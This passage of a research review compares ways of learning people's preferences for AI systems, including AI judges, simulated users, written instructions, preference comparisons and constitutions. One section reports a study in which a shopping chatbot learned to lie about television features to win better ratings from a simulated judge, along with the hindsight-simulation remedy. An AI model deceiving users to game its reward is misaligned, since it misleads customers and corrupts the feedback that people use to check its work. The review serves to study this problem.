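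Agreement depends on how clear the question is. Of the AI judges in earlier sections, the grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the human majority 92% of the time, but the three that applied OpenAI's Model Spec agreed with each other only about 72% of the time. When two judges disagree, at most one can match a given person, so at least half of the verdicts in the other 28% of cases would be wrong by that person's standard. On average, the judges would match that person at most about 86% of the time, and perhaps far less.

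The errors of simulated people suggest where AI judges will disagree with human ones. When Peng's twins rated creative ideas, they marked down those that came from humans. An AI judge that knows medicine well would also reject a reply that misstates the survival rate, although Ruth might well choose it. The AI's choice would help a developer who wants accurate replies, but it would mislead one who wants to know how Ruth takes bad news.

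AI judges can also be fooled in the same way as people. Liang and colleagues had a model play the customer and judge each conversation with a shopping chatbot as soon as it had decided what to buy. They trained the chatbot on these judgments, and it learned to make false claims that earned better ones. When asked for a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot said that two of the three on offer had it, but neither of those two did.

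### Judging after the outcome

The researchers' remedy, which they call hindsight simulation, was to simulate what happened next and show it to the judge before the judge chose. A customer who has heard a confident sales pitch expects a good television, and that expectation raises her rating. If she learns before rating that the television lacks 8K, the pitch no longer raises her rating. The simulator never sees the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't improve the predicted outcome. Even a somewhat inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to lie.

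The researchers then tested both versions of the chatbot on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K, questioned the chatbot and decided whether to buy. A purchase that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments in hindsight |
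|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally well until they learned what they had bought. The difference that then appeared was large, and it is good evidence that an AI judge with the right facts can produce a model that real people prefer. But the requirements the researchers gave participants defined success, and the outcome could be looked up in a product table. Nobody can look up what Ruth's spring would be like if she declined chemotherapy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

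The earlier paper *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to simulate an AI's behaviour before it acts. A program learns how its environment works, then invents behaviour for a user to label as good, unsafe or neutral. It invents some behaviour for which its reward model's predictions are uncertain and some that differs from anything it has shown before. It also shows the user the behaviour that the reward model rates highest and lowest, so the user can catch an overrated action before the AI takes it. In a simple navigation task, the resulting agent never entered a trap, while agents trained with older methods failed 75% of the time. The users in these experiments were programs that had the correct labels.

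*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the method with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a virtual arena so that a model could learn to simulate it. Contractors then watched simulated clips of an agent looking for apples and drew curves showing how well it was doing at each moment. In an arena with a cliff edge, the trained agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard method.

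The researchers told the contractors to give higher scores the closer the agent was to an apple. The contractors rated every moment as instructed, but their scores didn't reward eating the apple, which was the purpose of the task. An agent that maximised those scores would walk up to an apple and stand beside it forever, so the researchers added a bonus by hand for eating it.

### From short clips to whole histories

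The apple curves cover about 25,000 frames, or roughly seven minutes of behaviour, and took about ten hours to draw. At that pace, a person would need more than 20 years to judge three months of Ruth's life. She could give one rating per month instead, as in the earlier example, but no one has tested whether a model can predict such ratings. The people in these studies answered multiple-choice questions, played short games, watched clips and made hypothetical television purchases.

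The existing figures don't directly measure how well AI models would rate histories. The correlation of 0.20 in the twin studies describes how well twins distinguish one person from another on the same question. To choose between histories, the AI has to predict which one a given person would prefer. A generic model could do this well where people agree, as they would about a catastrophe, but fail where they disagree, as they do about the second round of chemotherapy.

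Even without systematic errors, weak predictions would lose most of the benefit of searching for a highly rated history. Suppose that simulated and real ratings of histories both follow bell curves, and the AI picks the history with the highest simulated rating out of 1,000. Its simulated rating will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between simulated and real ratings is 0.2, its real rating will be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.64, which Park and colleagues found for some kinds of survey question, it would be about 2.1.

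Errors in predicting events add to errors in predicting judgments. If a simulator gets the important events right 80% of the time, and the simulated Ruth judges events as Ruth would 80% of the time, both are right in only 64% of cases, assuming the errors are independent. A study that checks only the simulated Ruth's answers to fixed questions misses the errors in predicting events.

Researchers could begin to close this gap by asking people to rate simulated versions of the coming month, then to rate the actual month once they have lived it. This would test their ratings of the history that happened, but not of the ones the AI rejected. The study would also need a benchmark like the 79.5% for survey answers, but nobody knows how consistently a person would rate the same three months twice.

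## Which method best predicts the decisions people go on to make?

A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of Ruth's time. She would write for ten minutes, choose between pairs of replies for ten, and talk to an interviewer for ten so that a model could imitate her. She would then make twenty new decisions, and the researchers would count how many each method predicted correctly. None of the studies reviewed here did all of this, but several did part of it, usually by giving a language model people's words or past answers and having it predict their later answers.

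### Five minutes with GPT-4

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison. It proposes generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a person and then uses the answers to predict what she will decide. Each of the 388 participants tried one method on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of characters look like valid email addresses.

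Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 asked a second group yes-or-no questions, asked a third group open-ended questions, and invented test cases for a fourth group to judge. For articles only, two more groups marked real articles as interesting or not. They judged each article on its own, so the study did not test preference comparisons. Everyone had up to five minutes. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments.

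The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 when she did and 0.2 when she didn't. The researchers subtracted the score GPT-4 got without any information about the person. They also calculated a version that gave more credit to faster methods.

Questioning beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings on the plain score and in 7 of 10 on the score that rewarded speed. (The paper counts ten settings, although three kinds of question on three subjects make nine.) Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, but on the ethics of stealing bread the study had too few participants to show that the difference was more than chance. For articles, questioning also beat marking examples, and open-ended questions did especially well. A plausible reason is that someone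 who marks a tennis article as interesting may want to follow the professional game or to improve her own serve, and asking her can settle which.

On email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants had written rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted "user@domain.edu". This participant had left out an exception that was obvious once it came up.

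Participants didn't expect such gaps. They rated how well their paragraph covered their preferences on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after seeing the test cases. The average fell from 5.3 to 3.9 among those who wrote about articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 among those who wrote about stealing bread.

GPT-4's questions might have changed people's views instead of revealing them. Li and colleagues checked by comparing the final judgments of people who had answered questions with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no shift. But they compared group averages, so they would have missed changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

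They also replaced the participants with GPT-4 playing invented people, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons or a follower of Kant. The methods that worked better with these personas generally worked better with real people too for articles and emails, but not for stealing bread. So a developer who used simulated people to choose a method could have chosen badly for the subject closest to Ruth's case.

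These results are dated, because a June 2023 version of GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. Newer models would probably do both better. The finding that participants left things out is more lasting, because even a better model can't read exceptions they didn't write down.

### Past choices against written instructions

The closest later test used much newer models and real money. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems. Participants had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Then they made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a participant's earlier choices, and another saw only their instructions. Either copy's picks could determine the participant's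 bonus, which gave them a reason to write clearly.

The copy given past choices predicted 74% of the new decisions, and the copy given written instructions predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about 0.4 more correct predictions per 13 decisions. However, two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, and choosing twice takes much less effort than writing a good paragraph. A check with GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

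The participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When the researchers put an AI in the participants' position and had it write the instructions, its instructions predicted decisions about as well as the choices did. Among participants whose own instructions were closest to the AI's, the instructions predicted almost as well as the choices. So ordinary language could express the necessary information, but most people left some of it out.

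Some people were harder to describe than others. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If each amount of money has a fixed worth *u* to her, then

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), so she should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. Many people choose the 20% chance of $40 instead, a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Someone who does this and writes "I play it safe" has described only one of her two choices. Ellis and Huang found that people who showed such patterns more often were harder to predict by either method, especially from their instructions.

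Choices predicted later decisions better for about half the participants, instructions did for about a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When participants picked which of the two records the AI should use, they chose the better one no more often than chance. A settings page that let Ruth decide between describing herself and showing examples would therefore not reliably give the AI the better record.

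The test favored past choices in one respect, because seven of the 13 new problems were close variants of old ones, two of them with the stakes multiplied by ten. An AI that has seen someone decide nearly the same question needs little insight into her values to predict her answer. Ruth's sentence is vaguer than 13 choices between lotteries, but it at least applies to a conversation about chemotherapy.

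### Priorities and particular requests

AI replies differ in far more ways than lotteries do, and both kinds of record have done poorly at predicting which replies people choose. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's replies mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. The researchers used this personal information to predict choices they had held back. The information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11.

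One likely reason is that people's stated priorities were so alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of helpful replies at 90 on average and factual ones at 89, so a description of Ruth as someone who wants helpful, factual answers would fit nearly anyone.

People's ratings showed lasting differences between them, especially in how much they favored longer replies. But the typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Even two choices between lotteries gave the AI useful information, because each lottery is just a few prizes and probabilities, but a choice between replies could reflect tone, length, layout or many other things.

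Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings, and people who asked for shorter answers gave it less, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. If this carries over to Ruth, "ask me before you mention numbers" should predict her choices better than "be honest with me".

### Comparing outcomes instead of decisions

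Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* that asking people which of two patients should get an organ, as the kidney studies did, confuses means with ends. They instead had 26 people from academic communities compare the results of whole systems for allocating donor hearts in the United States, using six measures. In one comparison, switching from one system to another raised the average gain per heart from 9.7 to 10.4 years of life and one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%, but cut the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities from 62.6% to 57.2%.

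The researchers assumed that people weight the measures and add them up. They proved that without some such restriction, the number of answers needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of measures. Their program uses active learning and keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far.

Suppose there were only two measures, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. System A scores 0.8 on survival and 0.6 on fairness, and system B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Someone who prefers A must have

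0.8*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

so *w* is above 0.5, and one answer has eliminated half the possibilities. With six measures, the program needed about 40 answers per person on average, and between 17 and 74.

Each participant then answered ten new comparisons. The weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those that participants marked as too close to call. Thirteen participants had also explained some of their answers, so the researchers tried using three language models to improve the predictions for these people.

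| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| The person's weights | 82.3% |
| A language model with the person's answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
| The same, with the weights added | 72.3–79.2% |
| The weights when they clearly favoured one option, and otherwise the language model with the weights | 74.6–77.7% |

The explanations didn't improve the predictions. But the best language model got only about 4 fewer answers right out of 130 than the weights did, which could easily be chance. The language models were given the same choices that the weights came from, and without the weights they did 9 to 18 points worse. Much of that shortfall may be because they have trouble trading off six numbers at once. Because the models always had the choices, the study didn't test how well people's explanations would predict decisions on their own.

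Zilberstein and colleagues also designed an allocation policy around the participants' average weights. In a simulation of April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy. These percentages measure how well a policy satisfies the recorded weights, so they would be the same even if the weights misdescribed everyone. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life reached 92%, partly because participants gave years of life the largest weight (0.37). Most of the improvement over current policy therefore didn't require knowing the other five weights.

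### Summaries that people did not write

If an AI can describe people's preferences better than the people themselves can, developers could collect ratings and have a model put them into words. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information this loses. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short summary with phrases like "High tolerance for offensive language". Another model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. The tasks included political opinions, hate speech and moral judgments.

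The researchers measured information by how much it reduced the prediction error. If *L* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer, the share of information that a profile keeps is

(*L* with nothing − *L* with profile) / (*L* with nothing − *L* with ratings)

Suppose the model always gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 with no information about the person, and 0.60 with her ratings. A profile that keeps 70% of the information in those ratings would raise the probability to about 0.57.

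On the four largest datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70%. The original ratings predicted best, as expected, since a summary can't contain facts about a person that its source lacks. Profiles usually predicted better than demographic facts, but not on a survey of American opinion, where political affiliation was highly informative. In one of the four datasets, the researchers treated each value, right or duty as a rater, so the evidence about real people comes from the other three.

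On two datasets, assigning everyone to one of eight profiles predicted about as well as giving each person their own. In those datasets, a profile seems mostly to record which broad type a person belongs to. That might be enough to filter offensive comments, but it would help Ruth only if whether she wanted to hear the survival rate depended on her type.

These profiles, like the AI-written instructions for lotteries, show that a written description can capture most of what a person's answers reveal, but not that the person could have written the description.

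### Profiles from questionnaires

Developers could also start from a psychological questionnaire. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used one with 57 items. Each item describes a person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. The answers give scores for 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A score above zero means the value matters more to the respondent than their values do on average.

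For each request, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their system multiplies this rating by the person's score for that value and steers the reply towards the two values with the highest products. Suppose Ruth scores 1.5 on achievement, 1.0 on security and 0.8 on independence, and asks about chemotherapy. If the model rates achievement as irrelevant (0), security as somewhat relevant (0.5) and independence as central (1), the products are 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The reply should then stress her independence first and her security second.

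Giving the model only selected values worked better than giving it a person's full profile. The rank correlation between the person's values and those expressed in the reply was 0.13 without personalisation, 0.29 with the full profile and 0.37 with only the selected values, which included any relevant values the reply should play down. Further training raised the correlation to 0.52.

None of these figures measures how well a method predicts people's decisions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they are not trying to predict what users choose, and a language model scored the replies against the questionnaire. To check the model's scoring, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, and their ratings agreed moderately with the model's (a correlation of 0.48). But nobody tested whether people would act on advice based on their own profile or prefer it to another reply.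 They might not, since an ambitious person, for example, may want an adviser who questions her ambition.

### What counts as a correct prediction

The other studies counted a prediction as correct when it matched the person's next choice or judgment. This favours records of people's values that are based on their past choices, because the same distractions affect both the record and the test. Chen and colleagues found that length, formatting and refusal language, which were not in their survey, were linked to ratings at least as strongly as the text features they designed to match the stated priorities.

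Suppose Ruth makes 100 test choices. In 80 of them she picks the reply whose content is better by her own standards, and in 20 she picks a worse one because it is longer. A description that captured her standards perfectly would score 80%. A record that also captured her weakness for length could score 100%, so an assistant that pads its answers would do better on the test.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), fifty people who handle email at work ranked four features of an email, such as its urgency, and each made 15 choices between situations in which they might want an AI's help. Only the effort of writing the email significantly predicted their choices, while its urgency had almost no effect. The title implies that the choices show people's true preferences and that the rankings failed to predict them. But the emails were invented, and someone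 who says that urgency matters may be remembering a real deadline.

People's choices may differ from what they say because the choices contain random error. If this were the main reason, the mismatch should be larger for people whose choices keep changing. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the gap between the order of importance people reported and the order inferred from their choices did not differ significantly between stable and unstable participants. This is some evidence against random error as the main reason, but it leaves open whether people describe themselves wrongly or consistently choose wrongly.

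A mismatch can also come from how researchers measure a quality. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, people who gave a quality high priority did not favour replies that scored well on the matching text feature, but they did favour replies from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Somebody who asks for creativity may know what she wants even if a count of varied words doesn't detect it.

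Scoring against what people say would have the opposite bias. If Ruth's later statements were the standard, a record of her earlier statements would have an advantage, and it could repeat her pose as a brave patient without penalty. The questionnaire study has this bias because the profile that guided each reply was also used to judge it.

Researchers can sometimes identify a mistake without knowing anything about the person. For example, almost everyone would call it a mistake to choose a 50% chance of $10 over a 60% chance of $10. An AI that predicts this mistake scores higher on the test, but if it made the same choice on the person's behalf, they would win less on average. Lottery experiments often include pairs like this, as Ellis and Huang's did, and researchers could score the AI on whether it picks the better option. That wouldn't work for Ruth's decision about the survival rate,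 because no option is better by everyone's values.

For decisions like hers, researchers could at least run the test on another day. In the lottery experiment, the session took 27 minutes on average, so a passing mood could affect both the record and the test. Researchers could also show people where their words and choices conflict and ask which they stand by. In the email address example, the participant would presumably drop the written rule. Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't, would stand by her instruction rather than her choice.

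### The comparisons still missing

The lottery experiment compared written descriptions directly with past choices, and the GATE study compared paragraphs with marked examples. None of the studies reviewed here tests whether simulated evaluation predicts someone's decisions better than a written description or preference comparisons do. Research on digital twins comes closest, but it compares the twins mainly with guesses, demographic facts and other versions of the same simulation.

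One difficulty is that a simulation of a person has to be built from information about that person. When GPT-4 predicted a participant's answers from her paragraph, it was already a crude simulation of her. Park and colleagues found that interviews and other survey answers worked about equally well for building such simulations, but that doesn't show whether it helps to have a simulated person judge the consequences of each option, as Hibbard proposes.

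A direct test would give two systems the same material about Ruth, say her sentence and forty of her choices. One would predict her next decision directly from this material. The other would predict what each option leads to, have a simulated Ruth rate the results, and pick the higher-rated option. The new decisions should be unlike the forty choices, because a system that has already seen nearly the same decision has little need to predict its consequences.

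## Which method produces a specification that people accept as their own?

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built two models of each participant, one from their choices and one from rules they had set, and asked participants which model better represented their beliefs.

The participants had a practical reason to care about the algorithm they helped design. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Its staff decided by hand which organisation got each donation, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the food. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share donations more evenly, and the researchers recruited its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations to work on it.

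In the first session, each participant chose between two possible recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in travel time, neighbourhood poverty, weeks since the last donation and several other factors, and a program fitted a model's weights to the choices. In the next session, participants built their own model by giving points to each level of each factor. They tried it on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. Finally, they made 50 new choices and saw graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y. A researcher went through every new case in which the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's choice.

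Of the 23 people who started, 15 finished. Ten picked the model built from their choices, and five picked their own rules. If all 15 had picked by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer one method.

The order of the sessions also favoured the choice models. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their rules. For many of them, the choice model was therefore the newer of the two models, and it reflected what they had worked out while writing. One volunteer had preferred small organisations in some early choices and large ones in others. While writing the rules, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, and tried to stick to that in the next round of choices.

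Some people who picked the choice model said that it weighed the factors with more nuance. Four of the five who picked their own rules said that the rules were better at weighing what mattered to them and ignoring what didn't. A choice model might, for example, give steadily more weight to larger organisations when the participant saw no reason to. The fifth chose his rules, which had predicted 76% of his new answers, over a choice model that had predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should rest on principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers, so the choice model's accuracy in predicting them didn't persuade him.

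All but one participant cared most about how closely each model represented their beliefs, and they judged this after seeing which of their answers each model had predicted wrongly. Among the 14 participants with complete data, the choice models matched 83% of the new answers on average and the rules matched 78%. The study therefore doesn't show which model people would have accepted if they had seen only the graphs.

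### What each kind of question leaves out

The two exercises also led people to think about different things. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while one called the scoring rules "robotic". One staff member gave a lot of weight to travel time in her comparisons, which reminded her of her daily work, but her rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. She said that the rules pushed her beyond her operational thinking, but she picked the model based on her comparisons because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A colleague with the same two models could reasonably have picked the rules.

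Using both exercises corrects some mistakes, because writing a rule exposes contradictory choices and choosing again shows whether the person accepts the rule. But neither exercise can recover a value that the list of factors leaves out. Lee and colleagues didn't tell participants whether a recipient was a shelter or a food pantry, for example, because that could hint at its clients' race, sex or age and invite bias. Someone who thought children should eat first couldn't have expressed this in either model.

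### Guessing principles from choices

Most people can't read a reward model, so they have nothing to accept or reject. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025) turns preference comparisons into written principles. A language model generates possible principles that could explain people's choices, and the method keeps the ones that best predict the choices in the whole dataset (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026, *Beyond Preferences*).

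Guesses about why someone preferred a reply can easily be wrong. In one example from a public dataset, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the chatbot apologises for not speaking the user's language and asks for the problem in English. In the other, which is longer, it names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer reply. She wrote that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive, particularly in asking for English. A reader who saw only her choice might have guessed that she valued the longer reply's completeness.

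If the friendlier reply is usually also the more detailed one, "be friendly" and "be detailed" will predict choices about equally well, and more choices of the same kind won't distinguish between the two principles. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

Bell and colleagues propose Grounded Constitutional AI, which adds two kinds of text. One is the reasons that annotators gave for their choices. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, and the method then groups similar principles and summarises each group. It scores each summary by

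correct predictions / (relevant choices + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator keeps a principle from scoring well after one or two lucky predictions, but it also lowers the scores of principles that are rarely relevant. A principle about self-harm that was relevant to six choices and predicted all of them would score 6/15, or 0.40. A principle about directness that was relevant to 1,000 choices and predicted 600 of them would score 600/1,009, or 0.59.

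The other addition brings in such rare concerns through a survey that asked people, before they used any of the models, what principles an AI should follow in every task. The method searches for groups of statements that closely agree. In their test, Bell and colleagues took five principles from each source.

They also counted how often keywords for six themes appeared in the two kinds of text.

| Theme | Reasons for choices | General statements |
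|---|---|---|
| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Direct | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safe | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethical | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fair | 0.7% | 11.5% |

People who explained a choice mostly wrote about correct and direct answers. Those who described an AI in general also cared about correctness, but mentioned tone, safety and fairness far more often. Bell and colleagues argue that people seldom mention principles a model already follows, since an annotator who never sees a slur has no reason to object to one. This is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the texts came from different people and because longer texts are more likely to contain a keyword.

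### Ten principles together and one at a time

Bell and colleagues reimplemented the inverse method and showed 51 people the constitution it produced beside the new one. For their own use, 41 people preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the other. For governing AI in the United States, 40 preferred the new one and 10 the other, with one tie. On moral grounding, 43 judged the new one better and 2 the other, with six ties.

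The new constitution was compared with a weak alternative, whose ten principles were almost all about style and helpfulness, such as using paragraphs and giving detailed answers. The new one also had principles about acting impartially and avoiding false or harmful information. Participants explained their two preferences in 102 short comments, and all 70 that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. These are the themes that the general statements supplied most often. The study did not test annotators' reasons without the general statements, so it doesn't show whether the reasons made the constitution more acceptable.

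Another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the full lists. Average agreement was above 4.3 out of 5 for both sets, and the sets did not differ significantly on personal or public use. The principles from the inverse method scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles work together matters to people. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone objects to "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer", and that readers notice a list has no principle about harm only when they see the whole list next to one that includes such a principle.

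The researchers then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models' accuracy differed by only about a third of a percentage point on a test of general knowledge and a test of social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its replies, compared with 37% for the other model. The standard benchmarks evidently didn't measure what the participants had cared about. The researchers labelled the replies to the 100 prompts themselves, to spare survey participants the toxic material.

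Adding people's reasons to their choices removes some wrong guesses about why they chose as they did. But it also keeps reasons that people invent, as participants in the choice blindness studies did when they explained choices they had never made. General statements bring back rare but serious concerns, but they don't settle how much weight each concern should get.

### Public votes

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked the public for principles instead of comparisons. People submitted statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as a constitution, and trained a model on it. Four members of the team did the rewriting, so the statements the public voted on differed slightly from those used in training.

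According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own. The paper also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. The voting platform softens this by favouring statements that appeal to several groups of voters. That may protect patients who dread hearing survival rates from a principle that would hurt them, but it doesn't add one that reflects what they want.

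Broad appeal also favours vague statements. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives examples that the process identified as shared values, including that the AI should always do the right thing and that it should be fun. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Nearly everyone can accept that, because each reader decides which qualities are good. A model trained on it would also have to decide which qualities are good. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied how far such models follow any particular principle.

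### Interviews about particular situations

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to get more specific answers with a method called moral graph elicitation. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and had each pick one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

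The cards separate values that people often call by the same name. For example, one card about honesty calls for matching each claim to the strength of the evidence. Another calls for noticing how words could be misread and inviting the other person's view. Ruth's "Be honest with me" could mean either, but the second fits better with asking her how much she wants to know.

To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, then asked participants whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser in that situation. These judgments formed the moral graph, a network of 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that passes credit along links. If people judge value B wiser than value A, and value C wiser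 than B, C gains from both judgments.

Ranking values with PageRank can give weight to experience without naming experts in advance. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since the value came from only 22% of those conversations, or about 13 people.

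Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The researchers also showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. For comparison, the researchers ran two public votes like those Huang and colleagues had used, and their own method scored higher on every relevant survey question.

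Approval this high is impressive on a topic as divisive as abortion, but participants had seen only their own card and a few others, not an AI's behaviour, because Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. The researchers had also left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases. GPT-4 wrote both the cards and the stories, so some of the approval may be for its prose. The researchers say it is unclear how much a convincing story could sway people's judgments of wisdom.

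The interviews give much less vague results than public votes, and they tie each value to a situation. But GPT-4 puts people's views into words, so the results still reflect whatever it tends to add or leave out.

### Correcting a model's inferences

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct a preference model while it learned from their choices. They were trying to solve the problem in the flurk example, that a choice doesn't show why the person made it.

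One method has a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into about ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films, or privacy and social harmony for moral dilemmas. The preference model can use only these dimensions to explain choices. In two experiments with about 450 people each, it predicted choices it hadn't been trained on more accurately with these dimensions than with the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

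Some participants also saw the model's inferences in words. After each of 20 choices, the program displayed three of them, such as that the person loves emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference. Another could change its level, for films from "prefer to skip" up to "love". The program then chose the weights θ that minimised

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

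where θ̄ is the set of weights that the person's corrections imply and μ is how strongly they count. The λ term keeps all the weights small. Because the misfit is a sum over choices, the corrections matter less as choices accumulate. They did help most when the program had seen only a few.

The table shows what the corrections added. For the last column, people compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used the corrections and one that didn't, on a six-point scale centred on zero. Positive numbers mean they preferred the summary that used the corrections.

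| Type of correction | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for corrected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Every group preferred the corrected summaries. People who kept or removed inferences liked their corrected summaries more than twice as much for films as for dilemmas. The film group also rated the corrected model's predictions as more accurate, although only the dilemma corrections improved accuracy.

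One explanation is that people recognised their own corrections. A viewer who has just confirmed several times that she loves emotional depth will find it in the summary and agree, even if she keeps choosing films with car chases. Another is that the summary was right about her and the choices were a poor test. The program had asked which film she would rather watch "right now", so her answers may have reflected her mood that evening more than her taste. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but it shows that people can endorse a summary more even when it predicts their choices no better.

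Corrections like these can stop a model from attributing a person's choice to the wrong feature of an option. But Ruth could correct only what the program displayed. If she chose a reply because it left room for her daughter to join the conversation, and none of the ten dimensions covered that, she would have nothing to edit.

### What endorsement shows

People can also reject a record because it is accurate. For example, Ruth, a patient who wants to seem brave, might delete a correct inference that she would rather not know her chances.

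Researchers could test how much people's approval of a summary depends on its wording. They could show each participant two summaries in the same style, one based on her own answers and one on a stranger's, and ask which is hers. If she can't tell, her approval of either is weak evidence that it describes her. Wojtowicz and colleagues made a similar comparison, but both summaries described the same person.

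People may also approve a principle without foreseeing its effects. Raters gave the inverse method's principles high marks when judging them one at a time, including "Directly answers the user's specific request." They never saw how the model trained on that constitution answered the hostile prompts, so their ratings, though sincere, covered only the principles as written.

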